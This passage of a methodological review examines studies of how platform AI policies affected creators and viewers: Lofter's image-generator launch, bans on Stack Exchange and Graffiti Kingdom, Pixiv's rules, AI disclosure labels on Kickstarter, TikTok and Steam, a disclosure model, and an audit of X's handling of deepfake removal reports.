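One such group is the 6,512 Lofter artists who joined eight months before the launch, around July 2022. Their comparison group is the 28,973 artists who joined 11 to 15 months before it. Those artists had also once been eight months old, but at some point between August and December 2022, when Lofter had no image generator. The estimate is then an ordinary difference-in-differences, with age in place of the calendar:

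effect = change in the newer group's uploads after month 8 − change in the older groups' uploads after month 8

The comparison starts at 11 months so that it covers three months without the tool. Artists who joined 11 months before the launch spent their eighth, ninth and tenth months on a site without it, while artists who joined nine months before would have met the tool after only one of those months. The researchers repeated the calculation for every group that had joined between 8 and 55 months before the launch (7 to 42 months on Graffiti Kingdom) and averaged the results.

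This design avoids the worst of the displacement problem, because uploads from 2022 cannot respond to something that happened in March 2023. The method still assumes no interference, meaning that one creator's exposure to the policy doesn't change what another creator does. Older members could break this assumption by influencing newer ones, so Huang and colleagues used a Granger test to check whether the older groups' uploads helped predict the newer group's. They dropped the pairs where the older uploads did help, 4 of 48 on Lofter and 5 of 36 on Graffiti Kingdom. Artists who joined at the same time surely influenced each other too, since protest spreads, but the researchers count that influence as part of the policy's effect.

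A second screen, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether the two groups' uploads had built up along similar curves before the policy. Every pair passed, but the test was very unlikely to reject any of them because it has only one data point for each month of a group's age. For the eight-month group, the largest gap between the curves would have to reach 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the test rejected the match at the usual 5% level. The actual gap was 0.125.

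The most important assumption is that artists with eight-month-old accounts behaved the same way in late 2022 as in spring 2023. Between those periods, China lifted most of its Covid restrictions and free image generators spread. National changes like these would push both sites in the same direction, so they can't explain why one fell and the other rose, though they could exaggerate the fall and hide part of the rise. To remove seasonal swings, Huang and colleagues also compared each artist's uploads with those from the same months of 2022, and again found a fall on one site and a rise on the other.

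### How much activity changed

The table gives the estimates for the first three months in two forms. The first is the change in the logarithm of one plus the number of works, the measure Ma and colleagues used for Stack Exchange questions. The second is the percentage change in the number of works, estimated directly with a Poisson regression.

| Month after the policy | Lofter, log(works + 1) | Lofter, works | Graffiti Kingdom, log(works + 1) | Graffiti Kingdom, works |
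|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.089 | −23% | +0.017 | +19% |
| 2 | −0.171 | −45% | +0.015 | +13% |
| 3 | −0.171 | −44% | +0.006 | −7% |

The two forms look contradictory because most accounts post nothing in a given month. Suppose that two of 20 artists upload one work each and the other 18 upload none. If one of the two stops, the number of works halves, but the average of log(works + 1) falls by only 0.035, which could be misread as a 3.5% drop in works.

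This probably explains why the same study has been reported with very different headline numbers. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, gives a drop of more than 15%, while *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) cites a 2023 draft as finding 40% to 50%. The larger figure is the better measure of how much less art appeared on Lofter, though it gives more weight to the heaviest uploaders.

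The fall on Lofter is hard to attribute to anything but the launch. Before the launch, the gap between newer and older groups never changed by more than 0.006 from one month to the next, but it changed by 0.089 in the first month afterward. A synthetic control estimate was about half as large in the second and third months (−0.09), so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The data omit artists who closed their accounts in protest, which would make the measured fall too small.

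The evidence for a rise on Graffiti Kingdom is much weaker. The first-month estimate of 0.017 is only about three times the largest monthly movement before the ban. After allowing for sampling error, a drift less than half the size of that movement would be enough to make the estimate indistinguishable from zero.

The estimated length of the rise depends on the comparison group. With the usual older groups, the rise disappears by the third month, consistent with the two months reported in the Marketing Science Institute summary. When Huang and colleagues extended the window to six months, they had to leave out the comparison groups closest in age, and the estimated rise stayed between 0.020 and 0.032 in all six months. In the comparison with the previous year, it grew from 0.06 in the first month to 0.15 in the third. A real, lasting effect should not depend this much on the choice of comparison.

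Two other things could have produced part of the rise. One is spillover from Lofter. Artists who posted on several sites cut their Lofter uploads more than others did, and any who already had accounts on Graffiti Kingdom may have uploaded more there, regardless of what they thought of its ban. The other is Graffiti Kingdom's review of earlier works for AI, which took place before the researchers collected their data. If the site deleted AI-generated images from the months before the ban, those months would look less active than they were, and activity would seem to rise.

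Huang and colleagues calculate their standard errors as if the 140,061 Lofter artists were separate pieces of evidence, but there was only one launch and one ban. They also tested whether activity on each site predicted when it would change its policy, and found that it did not. With 31 months of data, ten explanatory variables and a single policy date per site, that test had almost no chance of detecting a relationship.

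### The tool, the stance or the training data

Huang and colleagues conclude that creators respond to what they infer from a policy about AI's role on the site, the platform's commitment to human artists and future competition. This would mean the tool itself matters little. The best evidence is how briefly Lofter's tool existed. Lofter restricted it after one day and withdrew it after two, so it cannot have flooded the site with competing images. Yet uploads fell furthest in the second month. In the six-month estimates, the fall shrank from 0.117 in the second month to 0.077 in the sixth, so about two-thirds of it remained.

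The complaints support the same conclusion, with some reservations. According to the Marketing Science Institute summary, only 7% of artists' complaints were about the tool's functions, and the rest expressed broader worries about replacement, quality and copyright. The study sorted posts by keyword, so a post that said "AI art is theft" without naming the tool or the platform counted as a general complaint, even if the launch had provoked it. Eleven art students checked other parts of the text analysis, such as whether a post opposed AI art, but not this sorting. People's public complaints may also differ from their reasons for no longer uploading.

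A narrower explanation is that artists mainly worried that Lofter had used their work to train the tool, as *China's Largest Fanart Platform LOFTER Faces Creator Backlash* (Li, 2023) reports. Lofter denied this on the day of the launch and again on 16 March, in its second apology. An artist who did not believe the denial had good reason to stop uploading even after Lofter withdrew the tool, because the withdrawal did nothing about any images already taken.

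Fear about training data and a response to the platform's stance on AI would predict different reactions to Lofter's retreat. By mid-March the company had apologised twice, forbidden people to present AI-generated work as original and said that it had an anti-scraping system in operation. If artists simply followed the latest signal, these moves in their favour should have made uploads recover quickly. Perhaps artists thought the launch was sincere and the apologies were damage control, but the stance theory can explain that too, so it is hard to test with one event. A better test would need a platform that launches a similar tool with a believable promise never to train on its users' work.

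Lin's study of DeviantArt comes closer to separating the two. DeviantArt launched its generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022 and by default treated all artwork on the site as training data. It reversed that default two days later. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists, whose style an image generator can imitate, with 559 makers of physical crafts such as jewellery and dolls. Neither group used AI in their posted work. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works than expected from the comparison with craft makers (95% interval 6% to 34%). A simpler linear model gives a 12% drop that is not statistically significant.

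Lin then followed 1,467 of these artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists' posts fell by 24% on DeviantArt but by only 6% on Instagram, which is indistinguishable from zero. If AI in general had discouraged them, they should have posted less on both sites. They seem to have kept making pictures but withheld them from the site that had claimed them for training. However, the margins of error are wide enough that the gap between 24% and 6% is itself uncertain, and artists angry at DeviantArt's stance would also have stayed on Instagram. Lin's result therefore weakens the idea that AI discouraged the artists from working at all, but it does less to show whether they were reacting to DeviantArt's stance or to the use of their work as training data.

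About 11% of the artists in Lin's full sample adopted AI, and the adopters who were already on the site then published 55% to 60% more works. Whether a platform's tool reduces the total supply of art depends on how many artists adopt it, not only on whether the others withdraw.

The rise in posting on Graffiti Kingdom may also have a mechanical explanation. A ban removes images that compete with human work for viewers' attention, and artists may post more because more people see their work. Only an enforced ban would have this effect. Huang and colleagues argue that enforcement alone does not explain the rise, but the rise is too small and uncertain to be much evidence either way.

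### Why studies of question-and-answer bans disagree

Ma and colleagues found that bans on Stack Exchange brought in more questions. Wang and Zheng found instead that bans on the same network reduced the number and quality of both questions and answers, and that askers resolved fewer of their problems. They used generalized synthetic control, a version of the weighted-average method that allows for shared shocks affecting some communities more than others.

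Wang and Zheng offer two explanations. First, the human answers that partly replaced the deleted AI ones were on average even worse. Second, people who saw fewer and poorer answers asked fewer questions, especially those who had good ones. This is plausible for programming, where ChatGPT was already useful, and it fits Ma and colleagues' finding of slower answers in communities where ChatGPT was more reliable.

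The date of Stack Overflow's ban suggests a simpler explanation for Wang and Zheng's result. Their sample is mostly Stack Overflow, and *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) notes that the site banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was drawing programmers away from the site at the same time, and HUN-REN KRTK's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes a study that puts the drop in activity at 25%.

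If the comparison communities lost fewer visitors to ChatGPT, the difference will look like an effect of the ban. Synthetic control can't fix this, because its weights are based on the weeks before the ban, and ChatGPT was available for only five days of that period. Ma and colleagues' estimate is less exposed to this error, because their sample leaves out Stack Overflow and the bans it covers typically came several weeks later.

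*Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar and colleagues, is the study most exposed to confounding from ChatGPT's release. It compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community, and reports that people posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow after the ban. But Burtch, Lee and Chen, in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that ChatGPT's release reduced visits and questions on Stack Overflow but not activity in Reddit's developer communities. Given that finding, we would expect the fall that Borwankar and colleagues measured even if the ban had no effect.

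Compared with AskProgramming, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more positive in tone and more complex after the ban, and they received more upvotes, while the questions did not change. The changes may be small. In one robustness check on about 877,000 answers, the estimated rise in length is 0.37, or about a third of a word if length is a plain word count. The estimated gain in votes in the same check is about 0.8 per answer, which readers of the site would notice more.

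Borwankar and colleagues think that contributors whose expertise AI threatens put in extra effort to show what they know. ChatGPT could also have caused the change by answering the easy questions, leaving those that need longer and more complex answers.

To address this, they repeated the analysis around Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT, which was unrelated to ChatGPT's release, and found the same pattern. They also asked 440 people recruited online how they would answer questions on a forum that stopped allowing AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants said they would put in more effort (+0.62), be friendlier (+0.38) and show slightly more depth (+0.11). But participants saw both policies side by side, so they could easily guess the expected answer, and they could say they would try harder without having to do it. The Italian result is stronger evidence, though it concerns losing the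 tool altogether rather than a rule on one site.

The studies do agree that posts became longer and more effortful after bans, and Ma and colleagues found this in communities where Stack Overflow's timing was not an issue. *Regulating AI-Generated Content*, an unfinished study of 743 Reddit communities, suggests that bans reduce participation in informational communities and raise it in creative ones, but no published paper supports its figures yet.

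### Pixiv, where the rule and the generator arrived together

Even a well-designed study of Pixiv can be unable to isolate the effect of the site's rules on AI-generated works, because they arrived in the same month as the image generator that made them necessary. Pixiv introduced filters and separate rankings for these works in October 2022. NovelAI, an American service, launched an image tool for anime-style art on 3 October. Hackers released its model three days later, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), and anyone could then run it free on their own computer.

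*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses every post on Pixiv from April 2020 to June 2023. It compares illustrators with comic artists, because NovelAI could produce a good single picture but could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. In November 2022, AI works made up about 22% of new illustrations and 4% of new comics. Uploads by established illustrators fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends in the months before the decline.

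Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to NovelAI. But an illustrator's October included everything that happened in October:

estimate = effect of the generator + effect of the leak + effect of Pixiv's rules

Comic artists were under the same Pixiv rules as illustrators, so comparing the two groups would cancel out the effect of the rules if it were equal for both. It probably was not, since a filter that hides AI works changes far more for illustrators. The resulting error could go in either direction. Filters and separate rankings may have protected human illustrators, in which case the generator alone would have cut uploads by more than 10.1%. Or illustrators may have taken the new category as a sign that Pixiv accepted AI art, much as Lofter's artists interpreted the launch of its tool, and the rules would then have added to the fall in uploads.

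Some of the paper's other results favour the generator as the main cause. New bookmarks per illustration, a measure of attention, fell by roughly 30% relative to comics, and fell most for pictures based on the games and series that AI users copied most. Uploads followed the same pattern more weakly (p = 0.075). Competition from AI images would produce this pattern, but the rules could too, because a filter hides the most pictures where AI images are most common.

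Kim and colleagues also show that the average depends on whose uploads a study counts. The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half posted about 7% more. Lin studied only artists who had stayed active and had work featured on DeviantArt's front section, so the 21% drop in that study may overstate how ordinary users responded.

A later change at Pixiv offers a better chance to measure a rule's effect. In early May 2023 the site restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers filter AI works. Kim and colleagues ended their analysis in March to exclude this change. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) reports that the number of new human creators, which had been about 4% lower in early 2023 than a year earlier, rebounded after the May rules. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and new accounts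 may rise every May. Comic artists could again serve as the comparison group, since AI images had barely reached their category, provided that no generator as disruptive as NovelAI came out that spring.

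## What labels and disclosure rules did

A label can change how viewers treat a post, and a disclosure rule may also lead creators to stop using AI, hide it or post elsewhere. Even if every label cut its post's audience by a tenth, the platform's total views might not change, because those viewers could watch something else. A before-and-after study of a platform and a study of individual posts therefore measure different effects, and neither result can be inferred from the other.

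### A disclosure policy on a video platform

Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, estimated the effects of a disclosure policy at a large video platform. Because the policy covered every creator at once, they compared categories of video in which AI-generated content is common with categories in which it is rare. Plays and likes of AI-generated videos fell after the policy began. The results are preliminary, and the abstract gives the direction of the change but not its size.

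Both groups of categories contain some AI-generated videos, so researchers have to scale up the estimate as they would for partial enforcement. If AI-generated videos make up 40% of one group and 5% of the other, they would divide the difference-in-differences by 0.35. If viewers switch from the AI-heavy categories to the others, the estimate would be too large.

Growth in the number of AI-generated videos is a bigger worry, since it can reduce plays per video without any policy. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one channel of a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Between June 2024 and May 2025, when AI-generated uploads increased, the platform tended to show a typical new AI-generated video fewer times afterward. In 178,854 matched pairs, the platform also showed the AI-generated video less over 31 days than the human-made one,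 with a median gap of 59 showings. If uploads were growing fastest in the AI-heavy categories that Li and colleagues studied, plays per video would have fallen there anyway.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

Kickstarter, where people pledge money to creative projects that don't exist yet, has required creators to explain how they use AI since 29 August 2023, according to its *Introducing Our AI Policy*. The explanation appears in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared projects that ended in the year before the rule with those that ended in the year after, 35,832 in all. It counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of about 130 terms, such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", and about 15% of projects did.

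After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money (95% confidence interval about 28% to 50%) and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than the trend in other projects would predict. The two groups had moved together in the year before the rule, even though ChatGPT came out midway through that year, which supports the parallel trends assumption.

The drop is still hard to attribute to disclosure, because most of the AI-related projects probably disclosed nothing. After the rule, 1,220 of 20,514 projects disclosed AI use, and 1,185 of those contained one of the terms. If 15% of the later projects contained a term, that makes about 3,060, so only about 39% of them disclosed. The estimate averages over all 3,060. If disclosure alone caused the fall, the loss for a project that disclosed would be

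−0.507 ÷ 0.39 = −1.3 in logarithms, or about 73% of its money

Before the rule, projects that mentioned AI raised about 25% more than similar projects without AI, and afterwards they raised about 25% less. That drop seems far too large for the rule alone to explain. Something else probably also hurt these projects, and fading enthusiasm for AI is an obvious candidate.

The 39.8% also depends on how Wang and Liang measured money. They took the logarithm of the dollars raised plus one, which gives great weight to projects that raise nothing. If every AI-related project had raised $1,000, and 7 in every 100 then raised nothing while the rest were unchanged, total funding would fall by only 7%, but the average logarithm would fall by about 0.5, which converts to almost exactly the reported 39.8%. A direct estimate of dollars, like the Poisson regression that Huang and colleagues used for Lofter,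 would show whether the fall in funding was closer to 40% or 7%.

Wang and Liang also asked whether the wording of a disclosure matters. On Kickstarter, projects lost more when AI had done most of the work and when the disclosure was gushing, and less when it was specific and personal. Four online experiments, in which participants read edited versions of real disclosures, showed the same pattern. Because each experiment compared one disclosure with another, the results can help creators who have to write one, but they don't test whether having to disclose costs projects 40% of their funding.

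### China's national rules

China's labelling rules of September 2025 are the largest change of this kind, but researchers do not seem to have published estimates of their effects yet. The rules bind AI services, platforms and users (Qiao, 2025, *China's New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect*), so no large Chinese platform can serve as a comparison group. Comparing outcomes before and after September 2025 is also difficult because some platforms acted earlier. *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports that Douyin already required labels on virtual humans in 2023, and that Douyin and Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle platform, told creators in August 2025 how to declare AI use.

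Researchers at Hunan University registered an experiment, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (2026), that would randomly assign tags such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative" on a major knowledge-sharing platform from January to April 2026. The experiment could show how readers respond to the wording of a label, but not how the law affected the supply of posts.

### Why labelled videos can look more popular

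Li and colleagues also compared AI-generated videos with one another and found that those with a label got more engagement, whether the creator or the platform had added it. They suggest that disclosure eases viewers' distrust. Selection could produce the same result even if labels reduced views, for example if creators with larger audiences labeled more of their videos.

| | Videos labelled | Views without a label | Views with a label |
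|---|---|---|---|
| Established creators | 80 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Casual creators | 20 | 200 | 180 |

The labelled videos average (80 × 900 + 20 × 180) ÷ 100 = 756 views, and the unlabelled ones average (20 × 1,000 + 80 × 200) ÷ 100 = 360. Labelled videos appear to do about twice as well, even though each label reduced a video's views by 10%. Established creators might well disclose more often, since they have more to lose from a penalty.

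Labels that platforms add have a similar problem. A platform may check videos more carefully once they spread, in which case popularity causes the label. Li and colleagues plan to address this in later work.

Kuipers found the same pattern among videos with AI-related hashtags. Labelled videos had a higher median number of views on TikTok, but differences in likes, comments and shares relative to views were negligible on both TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Viewers could already tell from the hashtags that AI was involved, so a label added little information, and the gap in views probably reflects which creators use labels.

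Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts specialising in mass-produced AI content had posted over 80% of the AI-generated results in their TikTok searches, so the findings may reflect the habits of rather few accounts. They also noticed that Instagram's website did not display its AI label, so a post could count as labelled in a dataset even if nobody who viewed it there had seen the label.

The result reverses when the comparison posts are not mainly AI-generated. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) analysed TikTok posts from before and after disclosure became mandatory. The data cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' newsletter summary, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Posts with a disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*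 Most of those comparable posts were probably made without AI.

With about 131 posts per account, researchers can compare each creator's disclosed posts with the same creator's other posts, which controls for lasting differences between creators. The posts may still differ in other ways. If creators use AI when they are short of time, for example, those posts might have drawn fewer likes even without disclosure.

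### Games that declare AI use on Steam

Steam requires developers to declare AI use on a game's store page. Market analyst Ross Burton examined 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% declared AI use. Those games received about 53% fewer reviews than others with similar publishers, developer experience and game type, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. Analysts often use review counts as a rough guide to sales, which Steam does not publish.

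Before Burton adjusted for those characteristics, the games without a declaration had only slightly more reviews. The 53% therefore depends heavily on which characteristics Burton adjusted for, and how. The adjustment widened the gap, which suggests that the games declaring AI had advantages that should have brought them more reviews. Critics of AI might expect the opposite, on the theory that inexperienced developers use AI most.

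Matching and adjustment can only account for recorded differences. A developer who is short of money may use AI for the artwork and also spend nothing on advertising, and the data don't include advertising budgets. Burton calculated that, to explain away the gap, such a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of AI use by 2.7 and cut reviews by 22%.

As PC Gamer quotes it, this cannot be right for the whole gap. A factor that cuts reviews by 22% could lower the average for AI games by at most 22%, even if every AI game had that factor and no other game did. Perhaps the threshold is the point at which the gap stops being statistically significant, which would be much easier to reach.

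A factor would have to be stronger to explain the 53% gap. Suppose poor marketing reduces a game's reviews by 70% and affects 80% of the AI games and 20% of the others. On average, the AI games would then get 44% as many reviews as a well-marketed game, and the others 86%, a gap of 49% even if AI had no effect. A marketing effect that large is plausible because game sales are so unequal, but a factor that divides the two groups so sharply would be unusual after adjustment for publisher and experience.

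Even perfect matching would leave one problem. Players may avoid a game because they read the declaration, or because they dislike how its AI-generated art looks, and every game in the sample was subject to Steam's rule. A store without the rule would help to separate the two, because researchers could compare the same game in both places. Imagine these average sales:

| | Steam | Store without the rule |
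|---|---|---|
| Games without AI | 1,000 | 200 |
| Games with AI | 470 | 110 |

Epic Games, whose chief executive Tim Sweeney objects to AI declarations, runs a rival store that might serve as a comparison for Steam. Games without AI sell five times as many copies on Steam as on Epic. At that ratio, the AI games would have sold 550 copies on Steam, but they sold 470, so the declaration reduced their sales by about 15%. The rest of the 53% gap comes from the games themselves. The 15% estimate would be too small if players who read the declaration on Steam then avoid the game everywhere.

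Developers who used AI without disclosing it also complicate the comparison, because their games count as made without it. Burton also found that AI made no difference for low-quality games and mattered most for accomplished developers. Players may react differently to the two groups, or the difference may arise because a game that would have had only three reviews can lose at most three.

### Experiments with identical posts

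Randomised experiments avoid the selection problem. In the German experiment with Instagram-style posts, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the label "AI-generated" lowered the believability ratings of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.42), or about a quarter of the typical distance between a rating and the average.

A "Misleading" label had almost the same effect (0.28), which suggests that people took either label as a general warning. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this with an American experiment from December 2023, in which "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The two experiments' intervals for "AI-generated" overlap, so the German effect of that label may not actually be larger.

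In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read an AI-generated message supporting one of four public policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages changed support for the policies by about the same amount whatever participants believed about the author. An argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a picture of a riot persuades only people who think the riot took place. The researchers chose policies that few people had firm views on, so a label might matter more on a heated subject.

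AI labels seem to reduce engagement. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes experiments in which identical content got less engagement when it carried an AI label. The drop was substantial for fully AI-generated posts and much smaller for posts that AI had only enhanced, and the effect was strongest for emotional content.

Carney and colleagues traced the effect to parasocial connection, the one-sided bond people form with creators they follow. In their eight preregistered experiments, viewers felt less connected to a creator who disclosed AI use, partly because they assumed the creator had made less effort. The effect disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require skill, according to Science Says.

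Familiarity may also matter. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a large field experiment with virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products. Disclosure generally provoked negative feelings, but among people who had dealt with such characters before, a very realistic one with a disclosure drew more engagement than a less humanlike one. If familiarity has a similar effect on ordinary posts, a 2024 estimate of a label's effect could already be too large for 2026.

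### Surveys and field data

Survey experiments can measure belief, which field data cannot. Someone may like an obviously fake video because it is funny, or watch a real one without believing it, so likes and views are poor evidence of what people believe. Surveys can also test label wordings that no platform uses.

But people in a survey always see the label, and on a platform they often don't. On the 0-to-1 scale, the German label lowered belief by about 0.09. If a platform labels a third of its deepfakes, as Rijsbosch and colleagues found, and 60% of the labels are visible without opening the description, as on Instagram, the average deepfake becomes less believable by about

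0.09 × 0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.018

before allowing for people who scroll past the label. Only field data can show whether viewers notice labels, and whether creators respond to them.

A randomised test on a live site can combine some of the strengths of both. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with a car marketplace in Asia that showed summaries of customer reviews on its product pages. Between November 2024 and August 2025, they randomly varied the summaries shown to 152,634 users. Some summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses and others only its strengths, and some were labelled as AI-generated. The table leaves out summaries that the site attributed to a human editor. Each row covers roughly 70,000 user-car pairs.

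| Summary | Label | Asked for a dealer appointment | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

On the balanced summaries, the AI label raised requests for appointments by almost a fifth and nearly halved purchases, though there were so few purchases that the true fall could be anywhere from about 23% to 65%. Choi and colleagues think users expected an AI to have read all the reviews, and so took both the praise and the criticism more seriously. In their view, the criticism then mattered more when users had to commit about $62,000. On the summaries that listed only strengths, the label made no visible difference to purchases.

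The test covered text that the marketplace itself displayed, not posts by its users, so it cannot show how creators would respond. The choice of outcome matters because a researcher who measured only appointments would have recommended the label, while one who measured sales would have advised against it.

### When a platform gains from requiring disclosure

A platform can label AI-generated content using only its own detection software, or it can also require creators to disclose it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) modeled this choice mathematically in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* In their model, each creator makes one item, by hand or with AI, and earns money in proportion to how much it engages viewers. The platform takes a share.

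| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r | The platform's share of revenue | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of making an item by hand | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost with AI, as a fraction of c | 0.5 |
| v | Engagement with an AI-generated item if viewers don't know (1 for a human-made item) | varies |
| f | Fraction of v that remains once viewers know | 0 to 1 |
| β | Chance that the software classifies an item correctly | 0.6 |
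| k | Further fraction that remains if the platform catches a creator hiding AI use | 0.8 |
| p | Penalty for hiding it | chosen by the platform |

The values of r, c, β and k are those in the paper's figures. Under a disclosure rule, a creator compares three profits:

human-made: (1 − r) − c

AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc

AI, hidden: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Without the rule there is no penalty and no extra loss of trust, so a creator who uses AI expects (1 − r)[βfv + (1 − β)v] − δc. Creators differ only in f, which is low in fields where audiences care about authenticity. Wu and colleagues assume f is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

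The platform has a reason to discourage some AI use because creators keep all the savings from cheaper production, while the platform earns only from engagement. Suppose an AI-generated item is somewhat less engaging than a human-made one (v = 0.8). With detection alone, the formulas give 33% of creators using AI and total engagement of 0.91, compared with 1 if every item were human-made. With a disclosure rule, only 20% use AI, all of them disclose it, and engagement is 0.95. The creators who stop using AI are those whose audiences mind it the most. The platform earns 4% more than with detection alone, while creators as a group earn 3% less.

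Suppose that AI-generated items are twice as engaging as human-made ones. With detection alone, everyone uses AI and total engagement is 1.40. Under a disclosure rule, total engagement is at most 1.31, even if the platform sets the penalty at zero, because viewers discount items that creators disclose as AI-generated and trust items even less when the software exposes undisclosed AI use.

Wu and colleagues conclude that requiring disclosure is the better policy only when both the quality of AI-generated content and the savings from using it are intermediate. With the values above, this holds when v is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Below that range nobody uses AI, so the two policies give the same result. As AI improves, the best penalty goes from strict to moderate to zero.

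The model rests on an assumption about viewers that the evidence does not support well. If f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, knowing that AI made an item halves its engagement on average. The TikTok study found a loss of 7% to 8% in likes, which would make f about 0.92. Without any penalty, a creator in the model does better by disclosing whenever

f > (1 − β) ÷ (1 − kβ) = 0.4 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.77

At 0.92, every creator who used AI would disclose it willingly, but many real creators don't. Weak detection is one plausible reason. If the software catches only a third of AI-generated items, the threshold rises to about 0.91, and a creator facing a loss of 8% gains almost nothing by disclosing. Wu and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that detection is right more than half the time.

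In the model, creators also cannot move to another platform, and the platform faces no laws or public pressure. Both simplifications matter for Meta's December 2026 limits on unlabelled posts. A penalty makes sense in the model if AI-generated posts still engage people less than human-made ones. The Chinese data fit that condition, since viewers in Shi and colleagues' matched comparison watched AI-generated videos past the platform's minimum time 7.6 percentage points less often. But Meta was also under pressure from the Oversight Board, so it may have acted for reasons largely unrelated to engagement.

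## What removal, demotion and loss of pay did

There is less evidence about what removal, demotion and loss of pay did to AI-generated content than about what labels did. Their effects should be easier to see, because they act on the post or its creator's income rather than leaving viewers to decide whether to watch. The best study of removal covers 50 images on one platform. Researchers do not seem to have published any estimate of what demotion or loss of pay did to AI-generated posts, and the available figures are mostly companies' counts of their own actions.

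### One platform, two ways to report an image

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how X responded to reports of sexual deepfakes, before US federal law required platforms to remove them. They generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures. The researchers reported the posts of five accounts as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and those of the other five under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity.

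| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images X removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | – |
| Accounts X suspended temporarily | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The audit, unlike a comparison between platforms, tested both rules on the same site, using the same pictures and accounts that the researchers had set up to be almost identical. The researchers chose which kind of report each account got, so the audit is an experiment and does not need the parallel trends assumption.

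The effective sample is smaller than 50. X removed all the copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals look more like five decisions. Chance is still a poor explanation for the gap, because only one of the 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten puts all five suspended accounts in the copyright group.

The two kinds of report differed in more than their legal basis. The researchers sent the copyright reports a week later. They also made them longer, because X had responded to a brief copyright report in a trial run by asking for more information. X's nudity form required an official ID, and an invented woman cannot have a real one. X may have set the nudity reports aside for a reason that would not apply to a real victim, although it never replied to ask for anything. The audit therefore measures the effect of using one reporting channel instead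 of the other, including all these differences.

Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, reports that the lead author, Qiwei Li, attributes the gap to legal pressure. That is the most plausible explanation, but most victims of deepfakes can't use the copyright channel. The photographer owns the copyright in a photo, so a woman whose face someone has pasted onto another body usually has no claim. X also gives the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture. The test posts averaged only eight views in three weeks, so the audit can't show whether X acts faster when a picture spreads.

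### What the Take It Down Act changed

In 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish such images. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to offer a way to report intimate images, remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove duplicates (Techdirt, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, enforces these requirements, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring 25 could cost a platform about $1.3 million.

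This should be a large change for X. Reports through its nudity channel had led to no removals in 2024, and reporting one copy of a picture had left the duplicates online, even on the same account.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many images platforms now remove, or how quickly. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) point out in *Mapping the Burden* that the Act does not require platforms to report this. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters checked 16 platforms for reporting forms between 12 and 19 May and found them on every platform except Apple's. On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies it did not name, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act, but the number of complaints will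 depend on how many victims know about it.

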